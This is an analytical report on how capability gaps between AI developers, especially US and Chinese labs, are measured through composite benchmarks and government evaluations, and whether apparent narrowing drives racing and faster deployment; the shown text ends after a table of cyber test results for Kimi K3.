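# Closing capability gaps between AI labs: the evidence, and its effect on racing and the pressure to deploy

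## What a capability gap is and why its size matters

A capability gap is the difference between what a leading AI developer's best model can do and what a follower's best model can do. Analysts express it in test points or months of progress. Its size matters because many people treat a lead as spare time. A developer with a six-month lead can, in principle, use some of it for testing and safeguards and still release first, which a two-week lead doesn't allow. When a rival releases a strong model, commentators, investors and officials often conclude that the leader no longer has time to spare and must hurry. They could be wrong about the size of the gap or about how the leader will respond.

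Most of the debate concerns nine companies. The American ones are Anthropic (Claude, including the Fable and Mythos lines), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceXAI (Grok). The Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The Chinese list is far from complete, as *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. By contrast, the contest at the frontier, meaning the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

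In December 2026, two models from November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, share the released frontier, which counts only publicly available models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both top the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Their order varies by test. Fable 5.2 leads the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On a set of 206 hard professional tasks, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts Astra first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 second with 16.4% and the best version of Google's Gemini 4 at 10.9%. No Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten on 8 December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model, from MiniMax, a company outside the usual four, was twelfth,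 18 points behind Fable 5.2.

### Points and months

The gap in points is the leader's score minus the follower's, on the same scale and the same day. It is hard to interpret because 18 points on one index can't be compared with 18 points on another. A gap in months is easier to grasp, and labs also use months when deciding how long to hold a model back. If the frontier moves steadily, points can be converted to months. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains the ECI, found that the frontier on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to roughly 26 days.

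"Months behind" can still mean two things, which the analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

In an invented example, Lab A released models scoring 100 on 1 January 2025, 110 on 1 July 2025 and 120 on 1 January 2026. Lab B released models scoring 93 on 1 January 2025 and 105 on 1 January 2026, so on 1 January 2026 it trails A by 15 points. Straight lines through each lab's scores show A gaining 20 points a year and B gaining 12. A's line crossed 105 at the start of April 2025, so B's backward-looking lag is nine months. But at 12 points a year, B needs fifteen months to gain the missing 15 points and will reach 120 in April 2027.

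The two numbers differ because the backward-looking lag depends on how fast the leader made the same progress, and the forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower will. If B sped up to 30 points a year, its forward-looking lag would fall to six months while its backward-looking lag stayed at nine. People usually quote the backward-looking lag because the forward-looking one is a forecast, but it understates how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level if the follower is moving more slowly than the leader did.

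A follower can reach the leader's present level and still be behind. In April 2027 Lab B will be where Lab A was fifteen months earlier, but if A keeps its pace, it will have reached 145 by then. The forward-looking lag therefore predicts what the backward-looking lag will be when the follower reaches the leader's present level.

### How release dates move the gap

Capability inside a lab may grow fairly smoothly, but outsiders see it only on release days. Epoch AI compares the United States and China day by day. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model then available and measures how long ago the best US model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between the follower's releases, its best score stays the same, so the measured gap grows by one day each day. When the follower releases its next model, it seems to catch up all at once.

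The table applies this kind of rule to the invented labs through 2026. On 1 July, Lab B ships a model that scores 115, and on 1 August, Lab A ships one that scores 130.

| Date in 2026 | Lab A's best score | Lab B's best score | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 120 | 105 | 15 | 6 months |
| 30 June | 120 | 105 | 15 | 12 months |
| 1 July | 120 | 115 | 5 | 6 months |
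| 1 August | 130 | 115 | 15 | 7 months |

(The lag on 1 January is six months here, where the trend lines gave nine, because the rule counts from July 2025, when A released its first model better than 105.)

A journalist could truthfully report on 1 July that B had halved its lag overnight, and on 1 August that the gap in points had tripled in a month, even though that gap was the same size as on 1 January. A release by the leader widens the gap in points at once but leaves the backward-looking lag unchanged, because it does not alter the date on which the frontier passed the follower.

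Real rankings behave the same way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index shortly after its release in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because four American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). Huxiu reports that the gap on that index most recently widened from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the best US score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. A lagging rival's release prompts people to check the leaderboards, so they tend to look when the lag is near its lowest.

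A second difficulty is that a follower's score seldom exactly matches an earlier score of the leader. Lab B's 105, for example, falls between Lab A's 100 and 110. scaling01 describes three ways to estimate the lag. An analyst can count from the leader's nearest model above the follower, which gives six months and errs on the low side, since A presumably passed 105 on its way to 110. Counting from the nearest model below gives twelve months and errs on the high side. Fitting trend lines to both labs' scores, as in the first calculation, gives nine. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they smooth out the jumps on release days and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. But the result then depends on the shape of the curve, and if an alarming release is a true break in the trend, the averaging will hide it for a while.

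Using the ECI, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag at 4.4 months based on the nearest US model above it, 5.3 months based on the nearest below it and 6.1 months based on the trend lines. The last figure lies outside the range of the other two because it compares the US and Chinese trend lines rather than the model itself. The forward-looking estimate was longer. It gave Chinese models eleven months, with a range of about nine to fourteen, to match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. Those eleven months are counted from April, and under eight remained when Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July, so a forward-looking lag also needs a stated starting date.

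The size of a gap also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has reached another. In Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models for the first five months of 2026, the average lag is four months if an open model counts as level once the older closed model is not significantly better, and six months if the open model must score higher. That two-month difference is a large part of most published gaps, so a claim that a gap has narrowed since last year must rest on the same rule for both years.

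### Four different gaps

The gap between countries compares the best model from each country, whoever made it, so it equals the smallest gap among the trailing country's labs. If Moonshot leads China in July and MiniMax leads in December, China's lag can stay short while each company spends much of the year further behind. This matters more for China than for the United States because China has many developers that take turns in the lead. Epoch AI estimated that China's lag on the ECI has averaged seven months since 2023.

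Individual American labs are much closer together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, led the ECI with 166, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 164. At its usual pace, the frontier advances two points in less than two months. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. An official weighing export controls on chips will look at the gap between countries, while a lab that fears losing customers next quarter has more reason to watch other American labs. Evidence about one of these gaps does not apply to the other.

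Another gap is between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and closed models, which users reach only through a developer's service. It closely resembles the gap between China and the United States because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier US models are closed. The two gaps don't match exactly, since Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight. The time by which open-weight models lag closed ones is a rough estimate of how long a capability stays under its developer's control before anyone can run a model that has it, which would matter even if every developer were in the same country.

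All of these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, so they can miss part of the leader's advantage when its best models are still internal. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, though scaling01 cautions that this may have been an earlier version. Epoch AI warns that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate may understate the gap. Safety work has a similar effect. scaling01 guesses that longer testing at US labs could add another month to the true gap, and Kan and colleagues report that safety classifiers, which are filters that block risky requests, lower the overall scores of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A leader that tests for longer or filters more strictly will therefore seem to have a smaller lead over a rival that does neither, and others can then cite that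 smaller lead as a reason to be less cautious.

### From a rival's release to a lab's conduct

The claim that a narrower gap speeds up deployment assumes a chain of causes. A rival releases a strong model, and analysts and journalists interpret the release as a change in the gap. Their interpretation changes the perceived lead, which is the advantage that officials, investors, labs or the public believe a developer has. This puts pressure on governments and labs, and the labs respond by releasing sooner, testing less or weakening their safeguards.

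News coverage often combines several of these links. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew comparisons with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) discussed the resulting questions about how quickly China would close the gap alongside the Trump administration's unfinished debate over how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A month later, the summary of Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) said that China's advances had "intensified pressure on US rivals" and left American policy at a crossroads. That may well be right, but two events in the same week do not establish that one caused the other, and each link needs its own evidence.

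The evidence for the measured gap is scores on tests that the rival did not choose, compared by the same rule before and after the release. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 found that none of them covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. The evidence for the perceived lead is polls, market prices and official statements from just before and just after a release, compared with the measured gap. A lab that wrongly thinks it has lost its lead may feel as much pressure as one that really has, so the later links could hold even if the gap is not narrowing.

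Pressure is harder to establish. Officials and executives can cite a gap to justify something they already wanted, so a speech that mentions China is weak evidence of pressure. A decision that changed after a release would be much stronger evidence if records showed that the gap was the reason. It would also help to know whether the pressure eased when the gap widened again, as it did on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2026.

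Assessing the last link, conduct, requires comparing what the lab did with what it would otherwise have done. Useful evidence would include release dates compared with earlier plans, the number of weeks spent on testing, and changes to published safety commitments. Other explanations are always possible. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described the launch as coming during an industry price war and as the company approached a stock-market listing. Either would give a company reason to ship quickly, regardless of any change in the gap.

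## What composite benchmark indices show

A single benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of ability. Models of quite different ability can all get nearly full marks on an easy test, or close to nothing on a hard one. Developers also report different tests, so two models may share few results. Composite indices address both problems by combining many benchmarks in one score. People arguing about the gap often cite two of them, the ECI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which can disagree widely. In July 2026, one analyst found that a new Chinese model was about five months behind the frontier on the ECI but about six weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

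### Item response theory

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Models take the place of students, and benchmarks take the place of exams. The theory links a model's score on a benchmark to three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The exponent is zero when C equals D, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%.

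Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%, on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, but it is nearly useless at 130, where almost every model fails, and at 165, where almost every model succeeds.

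### Putting different tests on one scale

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests. In a hypothetical example, two tests each have a slope of 0.1, and the older one has a difficulty of 140. Model Z scores 73% on the older test, which puts its capability at 150, and 27% on the newer one, which must then have a difficulty of 160. Model X takes only the older test and scores 62%, so its capability is 145. Model Y takes only the newer test and scores 38%, so its capability is 155. Y's capability is therefore ten points higher than X's, even though its test score is lower.

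A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, so most comparisons are indirect, through models like Z. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power, so a steady rise over time comes from the scores and is not built into the method.

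The scale's zero point is arbitrary, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The size of a point is arbitrary too. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval, the range in which its score probably lies relative to those two. New results change the fit for every model, so a model's score can move slightly even when nobody has retested it.

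The method's strongest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say plainly that it can't, but they assumed it for simplicity. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A lab that concentrates on something few benchmarks cover will look further behind than its customers find it. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far those developers lag, which matters for China in particular.

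### Epoch's estimates of the lag

The average Chinese lag of seven months comes from daily comparisons between 2023 and December 2025. Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from four to fourteen months over that period. The longest lag came at the start, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. Because the average includes that early lag, it is a poor guide to 2026. But the lag was not obviously shrinking by the end of the period, since in December 2025 no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

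Epoch AI's comparisons of open-weight and closed models found shorter lags. Its October 2025 analysis found an average lag of three months since January 2023. Its analysis of 1 January to 28 May 2026 found a lag of four months, or 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points), which it described as slightly larger. The extra month means little, because a five-month average depends heavily on which models were released in that period, and the stricter matching rule alone adds two months.

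Epoch AI calculated the average gap of 8 points and the average lag of four months separately, so they need not match the long-run rate of 14 points a year, at which 8 points would correspond to about seven months. The gap is the daily difference in scores, averaged over time. To find the lag, Epoch refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. An open model can therefore be somewhat worse and still count as level, which shortens the lag but doesn't affect the gap in points.

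Treating small score differences as ties can shorten a measured lag by several months, because the frontier rises in steps. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, GPT-5 set the frontier at 150.0 in August 2025, and it hardly moved until Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on 18 November. A hypothetical open model that scores 149.5 and is the best available on 1 April 2026 would have a lag of 7.8 months under a strict rule, because it is behind GPT-5. If differences of up to one point count as noise, it ties with GPT-5 and with October's GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3, and the lag falls to 4.4 months. Under either rule, it is nine points behind that day's leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, which is equivalent to 7.7 months at the yearly rate of progress. The yearly rate averages over fast and slow stretches, whereas a lag depends on when the frontier crossed one particular level.

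### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With no official ECI score available, the analyst scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2) from early Epoch results and Moonshot's own. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

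Epoch AI's own score for Kimi K3, in its data of 1 September, was higher, at 157.3 (interval 154.7 to 159.7). The model is now nearly halfway between the same two OpenAI releases, so the bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds. Interpolating between their release dates gives 4.9 months, compared with scaling01's 5.3.

The interval around Kimi K3's score matters more than that revision. Even if the US scores were exact, the nearest US model above Kimi K3 would be 7.1 months older at the bottom of the interval and 2.8 months older at the top. The lag also depends on which US models are counted. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computing for each answer, set the ECI record in March and April. Without them, the first US model to beat Kimi K3's score is the standard GPT-5.5 of 23 April, and the lag is again 2.8 months.

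On the other index, Kimi K3 scored 57, which Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. scaling01 estimated the lag on this index at 1.2 to 1.6 months, based on the 37 days since Claude Fable 5's release and the 49 days since Opus 4.8's. The index's trend lines gave a lag of 2.9 months, compared with 6.1 months on the ECI. They also projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, while the ECI trend lines never cross.

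Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis uses a small set of evaluations, each with a fixed weight. In July, by scaling01's count, 58% of the weight was on short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. Both suited Kimi K3. The ECI gives more weight to mathematics, and on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The ECI also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that rank models by Elo ratings, including WebDev Arena, a web-design contest that Kimi K3 led.

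A fixed-weight index also counts a percentage point gained on an easy test as much as one gained on a hard test of the same weight. The ECI instead estimates difficulty from the results and gives more credit for success on hard benchmarks. The analyst scaling01 prefers the ECI mainly for this reason, but grants that the Artificial Analysis rankings match users' experience well and fairly measure everyday usefulness. A company choosing a coding assistant may reasonably care more about everyday usefulness.

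The 100-point cap on scores probably explains much less. Each further point is harder to gain near the cap, so a leader there would seem to stall while a follower caught up. If the index follows a logistic curve, moving from 57 to 60 takes an increase of 0.12 on the underlying scale, and moving from 87 to 90 takes 0.30. But Kimi K3's score of 57 was far from the cap, and when scaling01 corrected mathematically for the cap's effect, Moonshot and Z.ai still reached faster peak rates of progress than the US labs.

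This is one independent analyst's work, finished within days of the release and based partly on provisional data. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi gave a similar estimate of at least four months, with a best guess of six. That estimate is only partly independent because it also relies on a preliminary ECI result. Thezvi quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that Kimi K3's initial large-scale training was about eight months behind and that its later refinement was closer, partly because of distillation (training on another model's outputs).

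### When the tests change

The small gap on the Artificial Analysis index later widened, partly because the index changed. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. For the first time, most of the index (60%) uses private questions or hidden answers. The best open-weight model had trailed the leader by 3 points under the previous version. Under version 5 the gap was 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, at 46.

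Huxiu contrasts a US–China gap of 4 points in January with one of 18 in December, but the two figures come from different sets of tests. The change of version accounts for nine points of the increase, and later releases account for another six, nearly all from gains on the American side. The index also changed version at other times that autumn. The changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 three days later. With version 5, Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index that tracks capability over time on one continuous scale, which makes it better suited to measuring whether a gap has narrowed.

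An obvious explanation for the jump is that Chinese developers had trained on the public questions. Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, links the wider gap to both the move to private questions and a heavier weight on practical agentic work. The weight on agentic work can't fully explain the wider gap, since Huxiu reports that complex agentic tasks make up 55% of version 5, close to the share of agents and short coding that had seemed to favour Kimi K3 in July. Longer and harder tasks may affect the gap differently.

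Chinese models can do very well on individual private tests and still be far behind across a broad set of them, so the tests' secrecy can't fully explain the gap either. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work with thousands of input files, with an Elo rating of 1543 to Fable 5's 1574. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that asks whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code, Yang reports 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But DeepSeek's model scored 32 on the whole index, 18 points below Google's.

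Neither index adjusts for cost. In July this made little difference to the comparison between Kimi K3, which cost $0.94 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By December some Chinese models compared worse on cost. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the gap would have widened by more than the change in scores.

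### Gaps among US labs

The national comparison hides how much American companies' scores differ. This table gives each developer's best score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
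| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart, or about three weeks at the usual pace of progress, and the uncertainty intervals are far too wide to rank one above the other. Behind them, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and three Chinese developers were all within 2.2 points of one another. The three American companies in that group were roughly six to seven months behind the frontier, about as far as China, so only Anthropic and OpenAI held the American lead.

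This was a change from late 2025, when Ho and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all had models in a leading group of ten. The group spanned about 0.2 units on their original scale. The frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year, so the highest and lowest models in the group were perhaps four months apart.

Google trailed a Chinese lab for part of the summer. When Kimi K3 appeared, Google's best ECI score was 154.6, from February's Gemini 3.1 Pro. That was 2.7 points behind Kimi K3, and Google did not draw level until Gemini 3.7 Flash arrived on 13 August. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines also showed Google behind the Chinese labs. Google moved back ahead in October with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46, according to Artificial Analysis.

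The two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, have stayed close. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174 in its 11 November newsletter, and Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Their trend lines suggest a wider gap. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14, but Anthropic's figure drops to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score outsiders had to infer from Anthropic's own version of the index.

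### Is the lag narrowing?

A follower's lag looks smallest on the day it releases a model, so measuring on fixed dates gives a fairer series. The next table applies Epoch AI's day-by-day rule for the Chinese lag, with its one-point tolerance, to Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Date | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | 9.6 | 3.6 months |
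| 1 July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | DeepSeek-R1 (May), 142.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 months |
| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | 8.6 | 6.7 months |
| 1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 8.9 | 6.6 months |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 months |

These figures show little sign of a steady narrowing. The lag grew during the second half of 2025 and then held at around six or seven months, apart from a dip to 4.4 months when Kimi K3 came out. Individual entries are sensitive to small differences in score, though. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 0.05 points higher, it would have counted as level with o3-pro, and the lag in January 2026 would have been 4.8 months. Revisions to old scores also change the lag. On the September scores, DeepSeek-R1 was about one month behind when it was released in January 2025, whereas the shortest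 lag in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis was four months.

The lag in months can also stay level while the gap in capability grows. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by 6 points a year until September 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived, and it has risen by 14 points a year since. At those rates, a seven-month lag has grown from 3.5 points to about 8. This was thezvi's point in writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that the months were "denser now".

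The autumn releases probably widened the gap. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the upper edge of the range that Epoch AI's September trend had predicted for early November. The central forecast was 168. If Kimi K3's 157.3 were still the best Chinese score on 5 December, the lag would be nine months. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have all released newer models, and a score of 158 to 160 from any of them would reduce the lag to 7.4 months, while a score of 161 would reduce it to 5.9. In scaling01's July trend, Moonshot would not reach 161 until about 23 December. A Chinese model with that score would still be 13 points behind Fable 5.2, which is eleven months of progress at the long-run rate.

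Those December figures contain a further error because they mix scores from two fits of the index. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, while Epoch's November newsletter gave it 169. A three-point revision shifts the estimated lag by eleven weeks, which is more than the difference between most claims that the lag has narrowed and most claims that it hasn't.

The trend is less stable on the Artificial Analysis index. Up to October, the index supported the view that China was catching up, and scaling01 projected that Moonshot could overtake Anthropic on it as early as February 2027. Since October, the gap has widened from 12 points to 18 in Huxiu's figures. The tests did not change, so the widening is real on this index, but it reflects a single cluster of American releases, and one strong Chinese model could reverse much of it.

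## What government and held-out tests show

Many of the benchmarks behind the ECI are public, so developers can train on their questions or close copies. Developers also choose which of their results to publish. Two government bodies run separate tests that partly avoid both problems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares Chinese models with American ones across several subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tracks, among other things, how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Some of the tests are held-out, meaning their questions stay private. In 2026 both bodies also tested American models with the developers' outer safety filters switched off, so the filters did not make the American lead look smaller.

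### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI found that V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models, but that the best American model beat it on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, some of which were private. The lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

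Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI called it a modest improvement on V3.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
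| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The gap had nearly closed on the exam-style tests but remained wide on the cyber tests. GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by about three points on average in mathematics and by about the same in science and knowledge, and Kimi scored higher on SMT 2025. On the two cyber tests, GPT-5 led by an average of 24 points. Kimi also trailed Opus 4 on every cyber and software test, and Opus 4 had been available since May, so Moonshot was more than five months behind in those subjects. CAISI did not convert either set of results into months.

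CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. Like Epoch AI, CAISI combined the results using item response theory, but it used results from individual questions instead of whole-benchmark scores and gave every question the same slope. The estimate gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

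On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a lead of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. This conversion applies only to individual tasks. A benchmark also contains tasks that are easy for both models and tasks that neither can solve, so their overall scores usually differ by less.

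The eight-month lag is based on V4's similarity to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If GPT-5 also scores near 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in about eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. At that rate, V4's margin of error of 28 points either way equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated lag far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

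The next evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covered a model that Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. CAISI did not estimate the lag in months, but the release dates imply about six months. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 higher, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

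The tests changed between the first evaluation, which put the gap at eight months, and the July one, which put it at six. The July results omit ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning test on which V4 had scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%, and add ExploitBench, a cyber test. Of the eight tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead of V4 only on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard hacking puzzles, where it scored 39% to V4's estimated 32%. On the other seven, the two were within the margin of error. Some of the apparent catching up therefore probably comes from better cyber skills, and some from the absence of a test on which Chinese models did badly.

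### Cybersecurity

The two governments' most detailed work is on cyberattacks, where the lag of open-weight models is also the time defenders have to prepare.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. The first part of the test was 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill. They range from problems for someone with a general technical background to ones for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models of four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

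Both models were further behind on long tasks. UK AISI also asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even at release. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The results also can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or could not sustain a long plan.

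Together, the two kinds of test gave a lag of four to seven months. UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of six to ten months, so by its measurements the gap had narrowed. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had also reported a narrowing gap across AI in general, with open models four to eight months behind. That estimate used other organisations' data, so it can't serve as an earlier point in the cyber series.

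In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps, so the July estimate of its lag did not measure how long open-weight models would take to repeat them.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not repeated them. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release, with these results:

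| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| ExploitBench, tasks completed at the highest level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | not given |
| Simulated company network, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

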